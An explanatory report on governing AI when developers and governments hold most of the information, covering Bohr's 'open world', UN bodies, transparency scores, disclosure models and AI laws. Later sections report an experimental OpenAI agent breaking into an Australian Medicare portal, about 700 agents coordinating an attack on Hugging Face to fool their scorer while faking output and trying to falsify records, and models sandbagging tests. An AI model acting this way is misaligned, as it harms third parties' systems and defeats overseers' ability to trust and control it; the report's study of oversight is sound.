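# Multilateral deliberation on governing AI and similar technologies when firms and governments hold the information

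## What multilateral deliberation is and why information matters to it

Multilateral deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI) is discussion in which three or more states, under rules that apply to all of them, give one another reasons for and against ways of governing the technology. In 2025, the United Nations set up two bodies to support it. The physicist Niels Bohr urged something similar for atomic energy in the 1940s.

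Most of the countries that would have to agree on how to govern AI cannot examine it themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts (the UN Panel from here on), finds in its *Preliminary Report* that most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. The companies that make the models can examine them and also design most of the safety tests. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

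Those same companies would have to follow the rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, points out that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments that treat AI as a strategic asset may face a similar choice. So the parties best placed to say how dangerous a model is could lose out if they say it is dangerous.

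### The basic terms

"Multilateral" describes both the number of parties and the rules they meet under. The UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance is multilateral, while a meeting between the United States and China is bilateral, even if the rest of the world depends on its outcome.

In deliberation, participants give reasons and may change their views. Suppose a delegate wants a ban on AI models that anyone can download, but drops the demand after learning that hospitals in her region use such models to keep patient data inside the country. In bargaining, the parties exchange offers and concessions while their aims stay fixed. The same delegate would still want the ban, but would give it up in return for access to computing power. The outcome is the same, but if the claim about hospitals turns out to be false, the delegate who deliberated loses her reason for dropping the demand, while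 the bargain stands for as long as the computing power is provided. Real meetings mix deliberation and bargaining, and much of what happens in them is neither, since delegates often just read out positions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a developer is a company or public body that trains them. The frontier moves quickly, so a rule written for this year's frontier models may soon cover ordinary ones. The UN Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for such models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

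Information concentration means that a few firms or governments hold the facts others need to judge a technology. For example, a developer may know how often its model gave useful help with dangerous requests when testers switched off the safeguards, while a health ministry in a country where millions use the model does not.

States that want the same thing can still disagree about a safety rule because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose the rule costs *c*, the harm it would prevent costs *H*, and the chance of that harm without the rule is *p*. The rule is worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. If the rule costs 1 and the harm costs 20, the chance of harm must be above 5%. A state that puts the chance at 2% will oppose the rule, and a state that puts it at 10% will support it. A good test result could settle the disagreement. But if the developer runs ten tests and publishes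 only the eight reassuring ones, both estimates may fall below 5% even though no one has lied.

### The evidence dilemma

Even if firms and governments disclosed all their information honestly, policymakers would still have to decide when to act. Acting early means relying on weak evidence, but by the time strong evidence arrives, it may be too late. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) called this the evidence dilemma and warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that such measures can become entrenched.

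Some governance schemes, for example, use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs special care. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that this may make training thresholds less effective. A government that acted early may therefore have a rule based on the wrong measure, though waiting would have left it with no rule.

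The 2025 edition described two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. In the first, the parties agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. In the second, a developer must show evidence of safety before release, so a lack of evidence counts against release. Both still rely on the developer for much of the evidence.

Disclosure can make privately held evidence available, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has yet. The UN Panel reports that models may recognise when they are being tested and could then score lower on tests for dangerous abilities, and that methods for testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) remain underdeveloped. Even developers have only partial knowledge on these points. The Panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, methods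 for looking inside models and monitoring after release.

### Bohr's "open world"

The case for putting information first goes back to Bohr. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the British and American project to build an atomic bomb, and argued that the two governments should tell the Soviet Union about the weapon before using it. Aaserud recounts his efforts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Winston Churchill hardly let him explain himself in May 1944. Franklin Roosevelt listened with sympathy that August, but the two leaders then agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, *The Times* printed an article in which Bohr summarized his views but did not mention these approaches. After the war he tried American officials again in private, and only then made his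 efforts public. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) printed long passages from his earlier memoranda and asked for an "open world".

By this he meant "common knowledge about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country". The openness was to be mutual. In a March 1945 memorandum, he had already written that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control.

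Bohr argued that secrecy defeats agreement. The first country to build a bomb would not keep its lead, because methods would get simpler and any large industrial nation could follow. Safety therefore required an agreement that ruled out secret preparations, which meant that states would have to open their factories to one another. No government would do so without a guarantee that it would be safer as a result, and secrecy kept it from seeing what others were prepared to concede, which was its only way to judge whether they were sincere. In Bohr's view, by 1948 the barriers to contact had distorted what nations knew of each other's actions and motives, and had increased suspicion.

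Timing also mattered. Bohr wrote that an early offer could pass for friendly advice, but one made after rival preparations were far advanced would look like an attempt at coercion, to which no great nation would submit.

In 1944 he had treated openness as one of the terms of a future agreement on control. By 1948, with the UN talks on the 1946 plans for atomic energy making no progress, he wanted the countries that had pioneered the technology to offer openness first. He thought the offer would be useful even if others refused it, since a refusal would amount to admitting that their cause could not bear inspection. He would not join the 1950 Stockholm appeal for the abolition of nuclear weapons because, according to Aaserud, he insisted that any approach had to start from a full exchange of information.

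Bohr was a well-placed witness, but no government made the offer he proposed, so nobody knows what it would have achieved. The events of 1945 to 1950 fit his account, but they also fit the opposite one, in which states with opposed aims distrusted each other first and kept secrets as a result. Bohr himself gives these opposed aims considerable weight. Whichever account is right, the barriers were real. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter in a Soviet physics journal as its first appearance in Russian, 35 years after Bohr wrote it.

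A harder objection concerns information hazards, which are risks from the spread of true information, such as instructions for making a weapon. Bohr could ask for full access to scientific discoveries partly because making bomb material took specialized, large-scale work that inspectors could supervise, whereas copying an AI model takes far less. Once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), it has almost no means of preventing misuse, as the UN Panel notes. This is a reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason to withhold facts about a model, such as its test results, while the weights are kept secure. Bohr himself may have accepted some limits on openness. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in 1964 that Bohr wanted privacy to survive and openness to cover whatever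 might threaten the security of the world. The newsletter writer johnw reproduces the passage.

### From a test result to a rule

Bohr's 1945 memorandum also outlined a procedure. States would disclose the facts, a standing committee of experts would follow new developments, and an international organisation would adjust the controls as the committee advised. Applying this procedure to AI and adding the missing stages gives a sequence of six steps.

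For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

1. Somebody produces the information, here by running the tests. The developer has control at this point, because it chooses what to test and how hard to look.
2. The developer discloses the results, or an outsider checks them. The developer can hold them back, and its home government may be able to classify them.
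3. Experts assess what the results mean beside other evidence. Control lies with whoever appoints the experts and whoever decides what reaches them; the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), for instance, asks the UN Panel to synthesise existing research, so a result that nobody has published may never come before it.
4. Governments deliberate on the assessment. The chairs who choose the topics and write the summary can decide which facts get attention, and so can delegations with technical staff of their own.
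5. Negotiators turn the outcome into terms, such as a duty to test every model above a certain level of ability. A party that knows where its own models stand can press for a level just above them.
6. The parties keep the terms under review. Those under review hold much of the record, since they log the incidents and report on their own conduct.

Information missing at an early stage affects the later ones. If a company never runs a test, experts can at best notice that the result is missing, and negotiators will write terms without it. Review can help fill the gap later, because an unforeseen incident can lead to new tests. Full disclosure by developers would not solve every problem, since governments largely control the talks and the drafting, and a small delegation may have all the documents but nobody who can understand them.

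### Three aims

People who call for deliberation may want better decisions, meaning rules that actually reduce harm without imposing too great a burden. They may want decisions that people have reason to accept, even when they lose by them, because everyone affected had a hearing and can examine the grounds. Or they may want decisions that states and companies obey. All three aims appear in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which calls for impartial scientific knowledge, says that equity demands a meaningful role for more voices, and says that representation is not enough unless commitments lead to results. These aims are easy to confuse because they sometimes support each other, but a decision can achieve one without the others.

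A small group of well-informed countries might write excellent rules that other countries have little reason to accept. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. Even if the resulting texts were entirely right, a government among the 118 could fairly ask whether anyone had considered its situation. An assembly of all states, on the other hand, may hear everyone, reason carefully and still settle on a bad rule because the data it was given came from the eight reassuring tests.

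A state that accepts a rule as fair may still break it if it believes its rivals are secretly doing so. The advisory body found that compliance in AI governance often depends on goodwill. Compliance is also weak evidence that a rule is good, because companies will readily follow a rule that requires only what they already do, and weak states may follow one that strong states forced on them.

The aims also require different information. Making a better decision requires facts about the technology, whoever holds them. People who distrust the holder need a way to check those facts if they are to have reason to accept the decision. Compliance requires facts about what each party does after the agreement, which a state may refuse to supply even if it was glad to share its research.

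UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN Panel's first meeting in 2026 that its work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The second step is less certain. Even if the two states from the calculation above agree that the chance of harm is 10%, they will still disagree when the cost of the rule falls on one state's firms and the harm falls on the other's citizens. Their remaining disagreement is largely a matter for bargaining.

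### The path to resolution 79/325

Guterres convened the advisory body in October 2023, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. Its final report of September 2024 recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The member states decided to create both that month when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Negotiations over the details lasted into the following summer, and on 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, which excludes the military preparations that Bohr had expressly included in his open world.

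## How firms and governments come to hold the information

To study a frontier model closely, a researcher needs the model, enough computers to run it many times, and the freedom to publish the results. Developers have all three, and few others do. Information becomes concentrated in at least six ways, and outsiders lose access to something different in each.

### Where the information collects

Computing power is the easiest source to measure. The UN Panel estimates that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is in all other countries combined. These 2025 figures leave out any clusters that companies or armies keep secret. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models, and 91% of notable models came from private firms.

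People learn about AI by running experiments on computers, so access to computers affects who holds the information. A developer that trains many models can watch which abilities appear as it adds computation or changes the data. Outsiders without similar machines cannot repeat these experiments and have only the developer's account of them. Often they do not even know how much computation the developer used to train a model.

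Developers also use models internally before release, and some of these models never reach the public. Developers typically publish test results when they release a model, so until then outsiders do not know what it can do and may not know that it exists. If it misbehaves, the developer may have the only record.

Trade secrecy covers how a developer made the model, above all the training data. This makes test scores hard to interpret, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorised the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Publishing a model's weights does not solve this. The software organisation Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account of the data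 that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller disclosure is possible, however, and Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

Confidentiality terms restrict what people with inside knowledge can tell the public. Developers often hire outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and Wan and colleagues note that this work follows no common standard and that its independence is uncertain. A tester who has signed a strict agreement may be unable to disclose a serious fault. Even a milder term, such as a right for the developer to approve the text, would let the developer remove bad results, and readers would see neither those results nor the clause that allowed their removal.

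Industry funding affects which questions researchers ask. An honest scholar who depends on a developer's grant, or on free use of its model, can still avoid questions that would annoy the developer. Outsiders cannot see which studies were never done for lack of funding. The size of this effect in AI research is hard to establish. The UN Panel finds that studies of AI's economic effects lean towards rich countries and large firms, but easier access to data could also explain this pattern. People also move between academia and industry. Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. He and his colleagues disclosed the move and stated that the scores were final by then, and a co-author independently reviewed his contributions.

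Finally, governments can classify what they know. A state that tests a model for its use in cyberattacks can keep secret both the findings and the fact that it ran the tests. Governments can also cut off access to a model. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a US export order obliged the American developer Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Any foreign institute that was testing the model through Anthropic's service would have had to stop.

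### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure what developers make public. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology give a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its flagship model. For the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, they contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people then scored every item separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and each company could contest its result. The companies' replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

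The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most of the best-known developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, fell in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about how they had made their models:

| Part of the index | Items | Average score | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
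| Upstream: data, computation, methods | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Model: properties, access, tests, release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Downstream: use, monitoring, policies | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

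The fall in the average from 58 in 2024 to about 41 does not show that companies became that much more secretive, because the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged. They revised 36, often making them stricter, and replaced the rest. Better evidence of a decline comes from what particular companies stopped doing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, even though its score was among the highest. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

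A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. The index covers flagship models that companies have already released, so a developer could score 100 and still tell nobody about a more capable model it uses internally.

### The Medicare portal

In a 2026 case, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental agent that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure. According to the company's account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent then found a way into the non-public part of a portal for statistics on Medicare,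 Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

The break-in at the Medicare portal took place on 18 June, US time, or early on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. In July, in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company discovered the Medicare break-in only after that, when it began to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox the agency keeps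 for tips from the public, and staff opened the message the next afternoon.

The email was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys, but in its public statement less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the same review found activity at three other Australian public bodies.

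Government offices also added delays. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told the public on 24 September. He criticised the company for taking so long. He also said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Australia already held any trace the agent left on the server, but nobody there knew to look for it.

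In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The public knows about this one case because OpenAI went back to look and reported what it found. Nobody outside the developers can say how many similar incidents remain in unsearched logs.

### Why silence persists

In theory, a firm will disclose evidence about its safety if everyone knows it has the evidence and others can check it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), by the economist Sanford Grossman, and *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, showed that the firm will disclose because people would otherwise read its silence as bad news.

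Suppose that firms' safety runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each firm knows its own value and can either prove it or say nothing, but it cannot forge the proof. Each firm wants outsiders to think it is as safe as possible. If every firm stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would do better to show its evidence. Outsiders would then conclude that the silent firms were between 0 and 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25. The silent firms above 0.25 would then disclose theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

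Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the firm has evidence. Suppose a firm has evidence with probability *q* = 0.8, and a firm without evidence cannot prove that it has none. A firm with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one without evidence.

The firms that hide their evidence are those below some cut-off, *t*. Among all firms, a share 1 − *q* have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. Another share, *q* × *t*, have evidence and hide it, and their average safety is *t*/2. The average safety of all silent firms is therefore

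[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

Outsiders assign this value to any firm that says nothing. A firm exactly at the cut-off does equally well by speaking or keeping silent, so the value must equal *t*. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *q*)]

If 80% of firms have evidence about their safety (*q* = 0.8), the threshold *t* is √0.2 ÷ (1 + √0.2), or about 0.31. Firms whose evidence shows safety below 0.31 keep quiet. Out of 1,000 firms, 200 are silent because they have no evidence and about 247 because their evidence is bad, and outsiders cannot tell which are which.

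As *q* approaches 1, the square root and the cut-off both approach 0, and unravelling returns. But the cut-off falls slowly, and is still 0.18 when 95% of firms have evidence and 0.09 when 99% do. Even a small doubt about whether a firm has looked therefore lets firms withhold a good deal. A duty to run a particular test would thus help even without a duty to publish the result, because outsiders would know that a silent firm had a result.

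Dye's model fits the Medicare case fairly well. OpenAI had nothing to disclose until it searched its logs. By 12 August at the latest it had something to disclose, but the Australian government could not tell, because OpenAI was as silent in late August as it had been in July.

The model cannot explain why developers withhold facts that they obviously possess, such as how much computation they used. They may withhold them because disclosure hurts them, for example by helping rivals. Suppose everyone knows that the firm has evidence, but showing it lowers the firm's payoff by 0.1 on the same scale. A firm at the cut-off gets *t* − 0.1 by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 0.2, so every firm below 0.2 stays silent.

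Another possibility is that the audience does not hold a firm's silence against it. The index offers some support for this. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged around five times as many upstream points as the rest. Business customers can ask detailed questions and take their money elsewhere, while most people who use a chatbot never ask what data went into it. The business-oriented firms may also have fewer secrets worth keeping, since all except Amazon are relatively small players in frontier AI or absent from it. Either way, unravelling should push every company towards disclosure, and there is little sign of that. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, by the index's researchers, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

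### Claims that nobody can check

Firms often cannot prove what they disclose, although these models assume they can. For example, a developer may assure a regulator that its staff would report any serious problem, but the regulator cannot verify this. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information unverifiable claims can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things.

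The firm's safety is again uniform between 0 and 1. The regulator chooses how much freedom to give the firm, also between 0 and 1, and wants that number to match the firm's safety. The firm wants a number 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's choice and that side's ideal.

Exact reports will not work. If the regulator believed them, a firm at 0.5 would claim to be at 0.6. If the regulator then subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the firm would claim 0.7. A cruder message can still be credible. Suppose the firm says only that its safety is below or above some boundary, *a*. After hearing "below", the regulator chooses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. After hearing "above", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. A firm exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal, *a* + 0.1, has to lie halfway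 between the two choices:

*a* + 0.1 = 1/2 × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = 1/4 + *a*/2

This gives *a* = 0.3. The regulator grants either 0.15 or 0.65. A firm at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. A firm at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it tells the truth.

The firm cannot convey anything finer than two ranges. With these losses, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. Once the bias reaches 0.25, two ranges no longer fit, and the regulator learns nothing from the firm. Even when the bias is small, the firm may convey nothing, because a regulator who ignores every message gives it no reason to send a meaningful one.

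This leaves safe firms worse off. A firm at 0.95 receives 0.65, the same as a firm at 0.35, so it would gain from being able to prove its claim. Cryptography can sometimes make this possible without exposing the underlying secret. The speaker can also be a government. A government that tells others its laboratories are secure wants them to relax more than the facts may warrant, and in bargaining each side has a similar reason to misstate what it would accept.

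### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy protects people, most clearly when the information could help someone cause harm. In testing, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the company now offers the model only to approved security customers. Publishing the flaws before they were repaired would have helped attackers, but disclosing their number gave the public some idea of the model's abilities while giving attackers almost nothing to use.

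Developers also have to guard against theft. They have no more control over stolen weights than over released ones, which is a strong reason to keep a dangerous model's weights secret and not to disclose weaknesses in the systems that store them. That reason does not apply to the model's energy use or to the names of the organisations that tested it.

The commercial argument for secrecy is broader. A company that spends heavily to find a better way to train models will want to keep it from competitors, and might spend less if it could not. This can justify secrecy about training methods and perhaps data sources. But the company could publish the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data without revealing either. Commercial interest is also a poor guide to what should stay secret, because it gives companies a reason to hide embarrassing safety results that would hurt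 sales.

The transparency index gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy these arguments could justify. The average company missed 59 of the 100 points. About 25 of those were in the upstream part, which includes nearly everything a rival could use to copy the training process. Even if all of those omissions were justified, the other 34 points, or 58% of what was missing, would remain. Some of these omissions are also defensible, such as refusing to release weights, but it is much harder to defend not publishing how the company reports misuse or which outsiders tested the model before release. The count gives every item equal weight, although some matter more than others, and it leaves out internal models. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although a rival or a thief would gain less from IBM's models than from the most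 capable ones.

A good reason to keep information from the public may not be a reason to keep it from everyone. While the hole in the Medicare portal was open, announcing it would have invited others to use it. But Services Australia had to close the hole, so the same danger was a reason to tell the agency at once. This distinction is harder to apply between states. A developer may be willing to share dangerous test results with a security agency at home, which can keep them safe, but other governments then have to rely on what that agency chooses to pass on.

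## Disclosure duties and access for outsiders

Information leaves a developer mainly through laws that require it to report certain things to a regulator and agreements that give chosen outsiders access. The laws bind every developer they cover, but most of the information reported stays with one government. The agreements have given outsiders a much closer view, though the developer largely sets the terms.

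### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many purposes. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document certain facts for the authorities or for companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

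These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

The office first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, whom the Commission has not named, about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office.

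Accounts differ on the date and legal force of these requests. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 101 also allows fines for not complying with a request, so the title probably makes little difference. The answers go to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets.

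In the United States, individual states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

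The three laws treat serious incidents differently:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
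| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum penalty is €600 million, several hundred times the Californian one. The short European deadlines come from a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta has not signed.

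All of this relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own safety plan, but a company may pass only because it wrote a plan that required little.

### Incidents and the people who report them

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident puts no pressure on a company that has not looked for one. A report also may not reach the people affected. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare break-in under SB 53, the report would have gone to California, and the law would not have required anyone there to tell Australia.

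The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so any duty to report the break-in would probably depend on the fourth kind. The agents did try to falsify records of what they had done, but lawyers could dispute whether this raised the risk of catastrophe.

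Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he could not be sure the break-in was unprecedented because reporting such incidents "is still voluntary" (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, The Indian Express). Federal law still does not require companies to report them. In Europe, Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. At the time, the Commission could not penalize companies for failing to report, and it is unclear whether the duty to report covers agents in internal testing.

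Employees can report information that their company has not disclosed. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a whistleblower tool launched by the Commission and a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report suspected violations by its provider. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act on it. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

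SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators, although their work depends on what staff tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and the public has too little evidence to tell which account is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

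### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes can test a model without waiting for an incident, though in the United States they do so under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports the first two, from August 2024. They promised the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute. It could do so because the two institutes had an agreement with each other, which did not cover third countries.

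Early access can reveal faults that the developer has missed. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws the testers found that together could have let an attacker take over the computer and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

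The two institutes publish some of their work. In late 2024 they jointly released reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 CAISI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute publishes research on methods as well as results. Both institutes withhold details that would help an attacker and material that developers gave them in confidence. A foreign government can therefore learn a lot about how the institutes test, but much less about what they found in a particular American model.

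### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs the following weekend, and the two companies made contact around 20 July. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet.

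OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms they worked under. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

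They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They spoke at some length with nine of OpenAI's researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had restricted access to.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had meant to keep apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given an impossible task. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. About 7% of the transcripts contained output that the agents had faked, always on a small scale.

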